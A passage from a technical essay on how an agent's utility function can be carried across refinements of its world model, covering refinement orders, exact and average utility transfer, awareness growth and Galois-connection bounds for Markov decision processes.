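so Q₁(r(E₀)) must equal Q₀(E₀). In the room every set of old states is stable. Among the new states only whole blocks and unions of blocks are, because {warm and damp} goes to "warm" and comes back as both warm states. When a coarse-graining map defines the relation, the inequalities amount to step 3.

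For other relations, the two inequalities may require very little. Suppose r links every old environment to every new one. Then r(E₀) is the whole new model unless E₀ is empty, only the empty set and the full set are stable, and both inequalities hold for any two models with the same total probability.

The inequalities are also sometimes too strict. The jokers have no old counterpart, so r⁻¹({jokers}) is empty and the second inequality forces their probability to be 0. Armstrong therefore splits a refinement into two steps. First, a surjective partial function that satisfies the inequalities relates M to a provisional version of N. Then a better distribution replaces the provisional one. The jokers get their probability only in the second step, which the inequalities do not govern. Bayesian updating has a similar problem. An agent that learns the room is warm drops "cold", but the first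 inequality requires the 0.5 probability of "cold" to carry over to something in the new model. Armstrong first gave such updates as an example of a morphism and later acknowledged that they fail the inequalities. He then studied looser conditions and defined a length that measures how far a relation is from satisfying the inequalities.

A category theorist published an examination of the category in May 2022 and concluded that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms. The theorist approved of the way Q records only a model's predictions, so that two sets of equations that predict the same things give the same model. The main objection was that a relation either links two environments or does not, while the models assign probabilities. The proposed repair is to replace the relation with a joint distribution over pairs of old and new worlds, whose marginals are Q₀ and Q₁. Such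 a distribution is a transport plan for the Wasserstein distance. The repair is incomplete because a partial distribution may not have well-defined marginals.

Armstrong lists similar gaps in his slides, where he notes that the category does not integrate improvements to Q and doesn't integrate features well.

### From refinements to a partial order

Under the four-step test, refinement is transitive. Suppose q maps N onto M, and p maps a third model K onto N. Applying p and then q maps K onto M. Step 3 holds for the combined map because the block of s in K is the union of the blocks of the N-states that make up q⁻¹(s):

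P_K(p⁻¹(q⁻¹(s))) = P_N(q⁻¹(s)) = P_M(s).

For example, K might split "warm and damp" into a mouldy state with probability 0.05 and a clean one with 0.075. The three warm states then total 0.375 + 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.5, as M requires. Step 4 carries over in the same way.

Under Armstrong's definition, transitivity depends on what "at least as good" means. Suppose the room is in fact warm half the time and never damp when warm. The judge measures a distribution's error by adding up its gaps from the true probabilities.

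| Model | Warm and dry | Warm and damp | Cold | Error on its own states | Error on warm and cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | | |
| M | 0.5 for all warm rooms | (same) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| K | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

N refines M, since it is just as accurate about warmth. K refines N, since its total error is smaller. But K does not refine M, because it is worse on the only question M answers. The judge can avoid this inconsistency by requiring the new distribution to be at least as accurate on every set of old states. K would then not refine N, because it is less accurate about the two warm states taken together. This rule is stricter than Armstrong's and does not consider simplicity. He does not specify how much accuracy a gain in simplicity is worth, so two judges could apply his definition to the same models and disagree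 about which refines which.

Refinement is also reflexive, since every model maps onto itself. It is not antisymmetric, because two models can refine each other without being identical. For example, one may have the states "warm" and "cold" and the other "hot" and "chilly", with the same probabilities and rules for actions. Under the four-step test, finite models that refine each other can differ only in names. Each maps onto the other, so they have the same number of states, and so both maps match the states one to one and preserve all the probabilities. If models that differ only in names count as the same model, refinement is a partial order.

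Armstrong's looser definition would need more than this. Suppose a room is warm 60% of the time, and one model gives a probability of 50% while another gives 70%. The two models are equally far off, so each refines the other by the same measure of error, but no renaming makes them the same.

### Two maps that give opposite values

N ≽ M means only that some map passes the test. More than one map may pass, but transferring utilities requires a particular one.

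Suppose an agent moves between two rooms. Its old model has the states "east" and "west", each with probability 0.5. The agent can cross to the other room or press a button, which does nothing in this model. East has utility 10 and west has 0. No sensor distinguishes the rooms. The agent then learns a new model, in which the rooms are named A and B, the agent carries a lamp, and the button switches the lamp on or off.

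| State of N | Probability | Utility if A is east | Utility if B is east |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lamp on | 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| A, lamp off | 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| B, lamp on | 0.25 | 0 | 10 |
| B, lamp off | 0.25 | 0 | 10 |

Both maps pass all four steps. They cover both old states and give each state a probability of 0.5. Crossing moves the agent from one block to the other, and pressing the button leaves it in the same block. Yet an agent that adopts the first map will stay in the room that an agent using the second map will avoid.

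The test does exclude some maps. For example, a map could label the state "east" when the agent is in A with the lamp on or in B with the lamp off. The probabilities still add up, and crossing still swaps the blocks. But pressing the button would move the agent from east to west, which cannot happen in the old model. If the agent had no button, this map would pass too.

Both maps survive because swapping east and west changes nothing in the old model except the utilities, so if a map q passes the test, q followed by the swap also passes. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) defines the symmetries of a decision process as transformations that leave both the transitions and the rewards unchanged. The swap is not a symmetry by that definition, because it changes the rewards. Even before there is a new model, a judge can check for this problem by looking for rearrangements of the old states that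 preserve the probabilities and the effects of actions but change a utility. If one exists, the structure of the models does not determine how to transfer that utility.

This also means that two of de Blanc's requirements can conflict. Suppose the new model is an exact copy of the two-room model with different names. The translation should be a perfect matching, and it should depend only on structure. But there are two perfect matchings, and nothing in the structure distinguishes them. A rule that treated them evenly would send each new state to east and west with probability 0.5 each, which gives every state a utility of 5 and leaves the agent with no reason to prefer either room. De Blanc's search starts from a random map, so it would settle on one of the matchings by chance.

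### Large models allow many more maps

With 20 equally likely new states and two equally likely old ones, 184,756 maps pass step 3, one for each way of choosing 10 of the 20 new states. Step 4 removes many of them if the agent's actions have varied effects. But research on neural networks suggests that even a check like step 4 can be too easy to pass.

That research uses causal abstraction, which treats a network as the finer model and a simple algorithm as the coarser one. To test a proposed map between them, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment,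 they mapped untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models' outputs still changed as the algorithm predicted in 100% of tests.

As training went on, simpler maps were enough, so a map's simplicity is some evidence that the network works the way the map describes. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

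*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting maps to linear functions does not remove the problem. Its example is a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. Someone then looks for a rule by which "the woman" takes "are" and "the man" takes "is". A linear map can pick out a direction halfway between the idle neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is plural. Copying the value along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man also pushes the verb towards the plural, so the model passes the test for the rule although it never uses it. The paper reports similar false features in trained models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

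A judge can reduce this risk by preferring simple maps and checking them in situations that weren't used to choose them. Neither precaution would help with the two rooms, because both maps are equally simple and work equally well everywhere.

### What could choose between the maps

The judge can use the agent's sensors to choose between the maps, just as a thermometer ruled out swapping warm and cold. If a camera shows red walls in the east room and white walls in the west, the judge can add a fifth check, that P_N(o | x) = P_M(o | q(x)) for every reading o and new state x. Only the map that sends the red room to "east" passes.

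The agent's history can serve the same purpose. If the agent started in the east room and the new model has it starting in A, then A is the east room. Matching one moment is enough here, because the effects of crossing and of pressing the button determine how the other states match.

When the conditions in *Natural Latents* hold, observations determine the whole map from new states to old ones. If either of two observations alone reveals the old state, that state is information they share, so a new state that explains all their correlation also determines the old state. For example, photographs of the floor and the ceiling would be enough if each showed which room the agent was in. The map is unique for states with positive probability, because all the observations that can occur in a new state reveal the same old state. The theorem allows small errors in how much the observations reveal,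 but it assumes that both models predict them identically. An agent usually changes its model to get better predictions, so the guarantee covers only observations that the old model already predicted as well as the new one does.

If none of this settles the question, the judge may have to ask whoever set the goal. Work on belief gives this some support. Reverse Bayesianism holds that people who become aware of new possibilities should keep the ratios between their old probabilities. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of this rule gives the right results, and that we must also consider people's dispositional attitudes towards propositions they are not yet aware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes Mahtani's cases to show that we need an account of how awareness changes before we can say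 how to extend beliefs. For a judge of values, this suggests settling the map between the models before the utilities. A designer who never thought about lamps can still look into room A and say whether it is the room they meant by "east".

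## Carrying values along a refinement

Suppose the judge has found a coarse-graining map q from the new model N to the old model M and is confident that it is the right one. The judge can now apply the monotonicity criterion, which requires U′ to extend U along q:

value of q⁻¹(s) under U′ = U(s), for every state s of M.

This definition of preservation includes no measure of distance, so any error, however small, counts as a failure. If U′ assigns the warm block a value of 9.99 instead of 10, it fails just as it would at −500.

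Like the distances, the definition is too strict about harmless changes of scale, such as adding 5 to every utility or doubling it. A judge can allow for these by requiring only that the value of q⁻¹(s) be aU(s) + b, with the same a > 0 and b for every s. This makes the test weak when the old model is very small. With only two old states, utilities of 6 and 1 can replace 10 and 0 (a = 0.5, b = 1), and so can any other pair in the same order. From here on, the scale is fixed at a = 1 and b = 0.

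The judge still has to decide what the value of a block is when it contains several states.

### Exact transfer

The simplest rule gives each new state the utility of the old state that contains it:

U′(x) = U(q(x)).

De Blanc uses this formula too, with φ in place of q. Armstrong, who writes about reward functions, calls such a U′ a refactoring of U. In the room example, "warm and dry" and "warm and damp" both get 10, and "cold" gets 0.

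Exact transfer composes over two refinements. Suppose p maps a third model K onto N, and U″ is the exact transfer of U′ along p. Then for every state y of K

U″(y) = U′(p(y)) = U(q(p(y))).

The right-hand side is what the agent would get by transferring U directly from M to K, so passing through N doesn't change the result. If K splits "warm and damp" into a mouldy state and a clean one, both get 10 either way.

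The drawback of this consistency is that the agent can never care about a new distinction for its own sake, because it only ever uses the utilities 10 and 0, however fine the model becomes. If the refinement also passes the strict test for actions, each action has the same chance of leading to each block as it had in the old model. All the states in a block are worth the same, so a plan that was best before is still best, and the agent's behaviour need not change.

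An agent can still care about damp as a means if the new model corrects the old one. In the earlier heater example, warm rooms stayed warm more reliably if they were dry, so an agent with exact transfer might run a dehumidifier to keep the room warm. But it would not dry a room that was going to stay warm anyway, even if drying cost nothing and mould was growing on the walls. Because the designer never thought about mould, exact transfer leaves the agent permanently indifferent to it.

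### Jumps between neighbouring states

Thomas Colthurst raised another objection in a 2013 post that later appeared on LessWrong. Suppose an agent's old model has positions 0 to 9 on a line, and each position's utility is its number, so the agent wants to reach the far end. The new model has positions 0 to 99, and q sends each one to its tens digit. Under exact transfer, the agent gains nothing by walking from 10 to 19, then gains a full point by stepping to 20. Once it reaches 90, it has no reason to go on. Colthurst would prefer utilities that rise smoothly, such as x/10 for position x.

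A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ can be uncertain, in which case the utilities need not jump. For example, φ could send position 19 to old position 1 with probability 0.55 and to old position 2 with probability 0.45, giving it a utility of 1.45. If φ blends neighbouring blocks this way along the whole line, each step in the middle raises the utility by 0.1.

| New position | Exact transfer | Blended φ | x/10 − 0.45 |
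|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 19 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 95 | 9 | 9 | 9.05 |
| 99 | 9 | 9 | 9.45 |

The reply works in the middle of the line but not at the ends. An average of old utilities can't exceed the highest of them, so positions 95 to 99 are all worth 9 and the agent may stop four steps short. De Blanc's procedure also doesn't guarantee a blended map, and in the corridor example it blended only the middle cell.

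Some jumps in utility between neighbouring states are also correct. If the goal is to keep a dog inside a garden, utility should drop sharply at the fence. Deciding which states are neighbours also requires some notion of nearness, which the refinement order does not supply. Colthurst suggests treating states as near each other if some action moves a lot of probability from one to the other. This gives a distance between states of one model, which is a more modest requirement than a distance between models.

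Colthurst's remedy is to let utilities differ within a block as long as their average equals the old utility. (The formula x/10 narrowly fails this, since positions 10 to 19 would average 1.45 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere, as in the last column, fixes it.)

### Average transfer

Colthurst's average counts every state in a block equally. If the states have different probabilities, it makes more sense to weight them:

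Σ P_N(x) U′(x) / Σ P_N(x) = U(s), where both sums run over the states x in q⁻¹(s).

The weighting comes from a decision theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "the room is warm", and treats a broad proposition as a mixture of narrower ones. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

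"Warm" is the same proposition as "warm and dry, or warm and damp", so its utility must be the weighted average of theirs. Average transfer adds only the requirement that this average stay where it was. Three quarters of the warm block is dry, so utilities of 12 for dry and 4 for damp pass:

0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10.

Average transfer also composes, provided that both refinements keep the old probabilities. To show this for an old state s, we add up P_K(y)U″(y) over all the states y of K inside s, grouping them by the N-state x that contains them. Each group contributes P_N(x)U′(x) by average transfer from N to K, and the groups add up to P_M(s)U(s) by average transfer from M to N. Dividing by P_M(s) gives U(s), as average transfer from M to K requires.

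For example, let K split "warm and damp" into a mouldy state with probability 0.05 and utility −2 and a clean state with probability 0.075 and utility 8. Their weighted average utility is 4, which matches the utility of "warm and damp". The three warm states contribute 0.375 × 12 + 0.05 × (−2) + 0.075 × 8 = 5, and dividing by the 0.5 probability of "warm" gives 10.

The proof fails if probabilities change during the refinement, as they may under Armstrong's looser definition. Suppose the agent learns that half of all warm rooms are damp. It still values dry warm rooms at 12 and damp ones at 4, but the warm block is now worth 8. Exact transfer avoids this problem because its formula contains no probabilities.

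This agent has only learned something about rooms, so it would be odd to conclude that its values have changed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models people who become aware of new possibilities, and points out that their later beliefs can reflect ordinary learning as well as the new awareness. A judge can similarly separate learning from a change in values by computing the average with the probabilities the agent held before the new evidence arrived, which still gives 10 for the warm block.

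### A choice that average transfer reverses

The agent's choices can change even if the average value stays the same. Suppose the agent can use a steam heater, which always makes the room warm and damp, or an electric heater, which makes it warm and dry with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it cold.

| Heater | Result | Expected utility in M | With exact transfer | With average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
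| Steam | warm and damp | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Electric | warm and dry (0.8) or cold (0.2) | 8 | 8 | 9.6 |

Steam ranks above the electric heater under the old model and under exact transfer, but below it under average transfer with 12 and 4. This happens even though the refinement has no flaws, since the probabilities add up within blocks and each heater has the same chance of warming the room in both models.

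The reversal happens because the average of 10 is taken over warm rooms of which three quarters are dry, and neither heater produces dry rooms in that proportion. An action keeps its old expected utility if it leads to the states within each block in their usual proportions. If it favors particular states within a block, its expected utility can rise or fall.

A designer who dislikes mould would welcome this reversal, but average transfer also allows reversals that nobody would welcome. If dry has utility −10 and damp has utility 70, the average is still 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 70 = 10, but the agent tries to make warm rooms damp. Assigning 1,000 to dry and −2,960 to damp also gives an average of 10. In general, if a block contains k states, each with positive probability, fixing the average leaves k − 1 of their utilities free.

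The average constrains the utilities of rare states even less. A state that takes up one millionth of the warm block can have a utility of −1,000,000 if the rest of the block averages about 11. The agent would make large sacrifices to avoid that one state, and the judge would find nothing wrong with the average. Average transfer places no limit on the utility of a state with probability zero.

If the judge picks whichever of these assignments changes utilities least, the result will always be exact transfer, because it doesn't change them at all. The judge could instead set upper and lower bounds on the utility of each new state, and Galois connections can carry these bounds from one model to another.

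### Refining values deliberately

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a reason for agents to let utilities differ within a block, which makes average transfer easier to defend. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. They can fight over it or divide it. After some thought, they see that there are different ways of dividing it. The arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so giving each the part they want is better for both than an ordinary split. Under exact transfer, every way of dividing the orange would keep the same utility, and neither would see any advantage in this one.

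London and Mohseni consider an agent that is about to split an act A into two more specific acts. It does not yet know what utilities u₁ and u₂ it will give them, or what share w of A's probability will go to the first. It does have a probability distribution over the possible answers. Their refinement reflection principle requires that

U₀(A) = E[w u₁ + (1 − w) u₂],

where U₀(A) is the agent's current utility for A and E is its expectation. An agent that expected to value A more highly after thinking about it should value A more highly already.

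This principle is weaker than average transfer because it constrains only what the agent expects. Suppose heating the room is worth 10, and the agent is about to distinguish dry heating, with a share of 0.75, from steam heating. It expects to settle on utilities of either 12 and 8 or 10 and 6, with equal probability. The weighted averages are 11 and 9, so the expected average is 10 and the principle holds. But the agent is certain to violate average transfer, because neither average is 10. A judge who sees only the final 12 and 8 can't tell whether the agent followed the principle, and would need a record of what the agent expected beforehand.

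London and Mohseni prove that refining an act is worthwhile under these assumptions:

- The act is among the best that the agent currently has.
- The agent satisfies the reflection principle.
- Both of the more specific acts have positive probability.
- The agent thinks that u₁ and u₂ might differ.
- Refining costs nothing.

The agent's best act after refining then has a higher expected utility than its best act before. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them. Before refining, the agent has to accept the average, but afterwards it can pick the better act. In the heating example, its best act will be worth 12 or 10, or 11 on average, compared with 10 now. If each round of refining reduces utility by a fixed amount and gains less than the round before, the agent should continue until the next gain is smaller than that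 amount.

The assumption that u₁ and u₂ might differ rules out an agent that is sure to use exact transfer. For such an agent the two acts are always worth the same, so it gains nothing by refining.

The theorem gives agents a reason to refine their values, but it does little to help the judge decide whether the refined utilities are right, because it uses those same utilities to measure the gain. An agent that settled on −10 for dry heating and 70 for steam would count this as a gain of 60, far more than a sensible agent would find. London and Mohseni set aside changes that transform an agent's preferences and consider only more precise versions of commitments the agent already has. The judge cannot assume that a change is of this kind, since a corrupted goal and a more precise one may have the same average.

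The theorem also covers only distinctions between acts. An agent can choose a dry heater over a steam heater, but it can't choose dry weather over wet. The theorem therefore doesn't cover splitting "warm" by the weather outside, even though that split may be useful for planning.

### Growing awareness

The same disagreement between strict and expected preservation exists in the study of belief. Written as a formula, Reverse Bayesianism requires for any two old events E and F that

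P₁(E)/P₁(F) = P₀(E)/P₀(F),

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities before and after. In a refinement the old events still cover every possibility, so keeping the ratios means keeping the probabilities themselves. This is the judge's requirement that probabilities add up within blocks. In an expansion the old probabilities can all shrink to make room for something new, as long as they shrink in proportion.

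Richard Bradley endorsed a general version of the rule in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) as a way to keep changes of belief conservative. Bradley's *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022) addresses challenges to the book's account of growing awareness, among other topics.

The rule has clear counterexamples. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who had never considered special relativity. Once Einstein introduced the theory, it was evidence about propositions that physicists had already considered, and it could reasonably make one of those propositions more likely relative to another.

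Steele and Stefánsson propose a weaker principle, Awareness Reflection, under which people who expect their awareness to grow should give a proposition the same probability now that they expect to give it later. Suppose someone gives sunshine and cloud a probability of 0.4 each. They expect that, after thinking of other kinds of weather, they will give the two either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chances. The expected probabilities are still 0.4, so this person satisfies the principle, although they are certain to end up thinking one is three times as likely as the other. London and Mohseni's principle treats utilities in the same way.

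Similarly, if the only change ahead is that someone will become more aware, they should not now predict that their preference between two options will reverse. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a person who prefers the beach to staying home but predicts the opposite preference once they have thought of more kinds of weather. This person would pay now to rule out staying home later, so that they act on less awareness instead of more. That seems irrational unless the new awareness will transform them in some deeper way.

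The principle permits the reversal in the heater example if the agent didn't expect it. But if the agent expects its new damp sensor to turn it against steam heating, it should prefer the electric heater now. This is useful to an agent planning ahead, but the judge has a finished proposal to examine, and an agent could have made sound predictions and still ended up with the wrong utilities. Steele and Stefánsson also take people's basic ends as given, but the judge has to check them.

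Mahtani's proposal to consider people's dispositions helps more here. A designer who never thought about damp may still have been disposed to object to it, and asking them could settle whether "warm and damp" should be worth 10 or 4.

### States with no old counterpart

Both forms of transfer assume that every new state belongs to some old block, which an embedding does not guarantee. Suppose the old model covered rooms between 5 and 25 degrees and counted those above 18 as warm. The new model also covers a room at 60 degrees. That room is worth 10 if the goal was "warmer than 18 degrees", but much less if the goal was "warm enough to be comfortable". The two goals agree on every old state, so neither exact nor average transfer can determine which one to use.

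Armstrong says a refinement splinters a reward function when it has no unique natural refactoring on the new model. A refactoring must match the old rewards wherever q applies, and it is natural if it also extends them simply to the remaining states. For example, a reward for an object's momentum extends easily to a new theory in which momentum still makes sense. The reward for warmth splinters at 60 degrees because it has two simple extensions that disagree.

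Armstrong's carbon-13 example shows that a small change is enough for this to happen. An agent has learned to make diamonds from training examples in which the only carbon is carbon-12, the ordinary kind. In those examples, carbon-12 diamonds were good, while other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements were bad. The agent then gets some carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like another element, and both fit its training equally well. Armstrong concludes that the question of which is right has no answer, and that any method that gives one must have added an assumption.

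Exact transfer gives an answer once the judge has a map q. If q sends carbon-13 diamonds to the old state "diamond", they get its full utility. If q leaves them out, they have no old counterpart and get nothing from the transfer. The added assumption is therefore the choice of q, which already decides whether carbon-13 diamonds count. Average transfer leaves the question open even if q includes them. If diamonds were worth 100 and carbon-13 diamonds make up 1% of the block, they can be worth 0 as long as the other diamonds are worth about 101.

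Armstrong thinks such a simple example is misleading because realistic agents have more information to help them decide. If the diamond is for a wedding ring, or a company wants to sell it, that purpose may show whether carbon-13 is acceptable. An agent that also values beauty might accept carbon-13, while one that values purity might refuse it. The agent or its designer may also have preferences about how its goals should extend to new cases, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences.

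London and Mohseni mention using a catch-all to extend their principle to acts that nobody has thought of yet. The catch-all would again need a utility, but Steele and Stefánsson give a reason to think it sometimes has one. A person may prefer one option to another in every situation they can describe and still choose the other, because they fear what they have failed to think of. This makes sense if the first option's catch-all is bad enough. Their main example of a decision with unknown consequences is solar radiation management, a proposed technique for cooling the planet. Even when the catch-all has a utility, though, that utility limits only the average utility of the possibilities discovered in it. If the catch-all has a utility of 0, two equally likely discoveries can have utilities of 1,000 and −1,000, and either could be the good one.

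Colthurst also relies on meta-preferences, and tries to make them precise by giving the agent a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetric and simple ones. The agent would then adopt the most probable function whose averages match the old utilities. This would narrow down the choices that average transfer leaves open, but the designer has to supply the prior. Colthurst gives the example of an agent that is risk-averse about a resource X, preferring a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much, and that later discovers a resource Y. Unless Y can stand in for X, only a meta-preference would make the agent risk-averse about Y too. Colthurst sees no predetermined answer to how cautious the agent should be about Y, and a designer who hasn't considered the question may end up with an agent that gambles with it.

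## Bounding values with Galois connections

Average transfer puts almost no limit on the utility of a rare state. A judge could add a limit by requiring, for example, that every kind of warm room be worth between 0 and 15. Abstract interpretation is a theory from computer science of how facts like this pass between a detailed system and a coarser description of it. Cousot and Cousot (1977) named the theory and presented it as a single approach to many techniques for analysing programs.

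A program with a few whole-number variables may have more states than anyone can check. An analyst can instead track a rough property of each variable, such as its sign. If a variable is always positive, dividing by it will never crash the program, and the analyst can learn this without working out the variable's value.

### Describing numbers by their signs

On the detailed side of this example are sets of integers that a variable might hold, ordered by inclusion. On the coarse side are five descriptions: "none", "negative", "zero", "positive" and "unknown". "None" ranks below the three signs and "unknown" ranks above them. In both orders, lower means more informative. (The order on world models runs the other way, with the finer model on top.)

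The map α sends a set to the most informative description that covers it, so α({3, 8}) is "positive" and α({−1, 1}) is "unknown". The map γ sends a description to the set of all integers that fit it, so γ(positive) = {1, 2, 3, …}. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) Both maps preserve order, and they form a Galois connection because, for every set c and every description a,

α(c) ≤ a exactly when c ≤ γ(a).

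For c = {3, 8} and a = "positive", α(c) ≤ a and c ≤ γ(a) both mean that 3 and 8 are positive integers. Each map determines the other. Ranzato and Tapparo explain in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* that γ(a) is the largest detailed element whose description is at most a, and α(c) is the smallest description a for which c ≤ γ(a).

Now let f be an operation on sets of integers, such as adding 1 to every member. A coarse version f♯ of this operation is sound if α(f(c)) ≤ f♯(α(c)) for every c, which means that the coarse calculation never rules out anything that can happen. An f♯ that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. The most informative sound version is the best transformer,

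α∘f∘γ,

which takes all the integers that fit a description, applies f to them and describes the result. To see why it is the best, put c = γ(a) in the definition of soundness. This gives α(f(γ(a))) ≤ f♯(α(γ(a))). Since α(γ(a)) ≤ a, the right-hand side is at most f♯(a) for any order-preserving f♯.

A coarse version is complete if it loses nothing, meaning that α(f(c)) = f♯(α(c)) for every c. Addition has no complete version on signs. The sum of −1 and 1 is zero, but the analyst can only describe a negative number plus a positive one as "unknown". Ranzato and Tapparo give squaring as an operation that is complete on these five descriptions, which is true for single numbers but not for sets. The set {−1, 1} has the description "unknown", whose square is also "unknown", but squaring the set itself gives {1}, which is positive. Adding a sixth description, "nonzero", makes squaring complete.

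Incomplete descriptions cause false alarms. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car at a traffic light, modeled so that whenever the light is green, the car is driving at the next step. But none of the coarse descriptions covers exactly the two green states, so the analysis also follows what happens after other states and reports a violation that can't occur. Adding one that does removes the alarm. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to the field, notes that because of undecidability no tool can be complete for all programs, though some industrial tools raise very few false alarms.

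Losses can also build up from step to step. Zheng and Yao (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Analyzers* that combining the best transformers of two operations doesn't always give the best transformer of the combination. For example, adding 1 to a positive integer gives a positive integer, but subtracting 1 from a positive integer gives zero or more, which these signs can only represent as "unknown". Doing both leaves the integer unchanged, so the best transformer of the combination would give "positive".

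### The lowest and highest value in a block

Wachter and Zhang, in *Best Probabilistic Transformers* (2010), use Galois connections to analyse Markov decision processes. Their detailed objects are valuations, which give each state a number between 0 and 1. (Utilities with a known range can be rescaled to fit.) Their coarse objects are valuations of the blocks of a partition. Three maps connect the two:

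- α_l gives each block the lowest value among its states.
- α_u gives each block the highest value among its states.
- γ gives each state the value of its block.

One of their illustrations has 16 states in three blocks. The largest block has eight states with the values 0.3, 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so α_l gives it the minimum, 0, and α_u gives it the maximum, 0.8. Applying γ then gives each of the eight states a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.8, and the true values lie within these bounds.

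The highest value in a block is at most some number exactly when every value in the block is. So for any state valuation w and block valuation v,

α_u(w) ≤ v exactly when w ≤ γ(v),

which is a Galois connection. In the same way,

α_l(w) ≥ v exactly when w ≥ γ(v).

This is also a Galois connection, but with the order reversed, because a lower bound is more informative the higher it is.

Wachter and Zhang use these maps to bound the probability of reaching a goal. Let f turn a valuation w into a new one as follows. A goal state gets 1, and a state from which the goal is out of reach gets 0. Any other state s gets

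f(w)(s) = maxₐ Σ P(t | s, a) w(t), where the sum runs over all states t.

The smallest valuation that f leaves unchanged, its least fixed point, is the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state. (Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the worst.) Writing lfp for the least fixed point, they prove that

γ(lfp(α_l∘f∘γ)) ≤ lfp(f) ≤ γ(lfp(α_u∘f∘γ)).

The outer terms involve only one number per block. For finite models, we can compute them by starting with 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying the best transformer.

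For example, suppose an agent wants to warm a cold room, and its only action is to run the heater for an hour. The heater may break, and then the room stays cold for good. The new model distinguishes dry cold rooms from damp ones:

| Room now | Warm after an hour | Cold and dry after an hour | Heater broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold and dry | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| cold and damp | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

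The true probability of success from a dry room satisfies p = 0.6 + 0.25p, so it is 0.8. From a damp room it is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

With both kinds of room in one block, "cold", the lower bound v satisfies v = min(0.6 + 0.25v, 0.3 + 0.5v). Iterating from 0 gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and the values approach 0.6. The upper bound uses the maximum instead, and its values 0.6, 0.75 and 0.7875 approach 0.8. Both true probabilities lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The lower bound is looser than necessary because a damp room that stays cold has dried out by the next hour, but the coarse calculation allows it to still be damp.

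### Splitting a block

Splitting a block can never widen its bounds. For fixed values, this is because no part of a block can contain a value higher than the block's highest or lower than its lowest.

Fixed points take a little more work, because the bounds on one block depend on the bounds on others. Let F(w) give every state the highest value that f(w) takes in its block, so that F = γ∘α_u∘f, and let G be the same function after the split. Then G(w) ≤ F(w) for every w. Both functions preserve order, because raising w cannot lower f(w). If Gⁿ(0) ≤ Fⁿ(0) after n rounds, then

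Gⁿ⁺¹(0) = G(Gⁿ(0)) ≤ G(Fⁿ(0)) ≤ F(Fⁿ(0)) = Fⁿ⁺¹(0).

Both calculations start from 0, so the inequality holds after every round and in the limit. The split therefore can't raise the upper bound. The same argument with lowest values and reversed inequalities shows that it can't reduce the lower bound.

If the splitting continues until every block contains a single state, both bounds equal the true value. Since splitting never widens the bounds, the true value must lie between them at every earlier step.

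Splitting may not help much, though. If we split the block of eight states after the fourth, the first half contains the values 0.3, 0, 0.7 and 0.8, so its bounds are still 0 and 0.8. The second half has bounds of 0.1 and 0.4. Separating 0.7 and 0.8 from the other six values works better, giving bounds of 0.7 and 0.8 for one block and 0 and 0.4 for the other.

### Bounds as a game

*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) gets the same bounds from a two-player game. The first player picks a state in the current block, the second player picks an action available in that state, and chance decides the next block. When the second player tries to reach the goal, the probability of reaching it is a lower bound on the best achievable probability if the first player tries to prevent this, and an upper bound if the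 first player helps.

The first player stands for everything the coarse model leaves out, and the second for the agent's choices. Wachter and Zhang prove that one round of this game is a best transformer, so no other sound calculation on the same blocks can give tighter bounds.

Keeping the two players separate can give tighter bounds. In a small example from Kattenbelt and colleagues, the lowest achievable probability of reaching a target is 0.15, and the game bounds it between 0 and 0.5. If a single player made both kinds of choice, the bounds would be 0 and 1, which hold for any probability. Kattenbelt and colleagues also prove their results for the expected total reward collected before reaching the target, provided no reward is negative.

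A wide gap between the bounds shows that the blocks are too coarse, so Kattenbelt and colleagues split blocks until the gap is small enough. Their procedure starts with very few blocks and recomputes the bounds after each round of splitting. One way to split a block is to separate the states that attain its lower bound from those that attain its upper bound, with further groups for states that attain both or neither.

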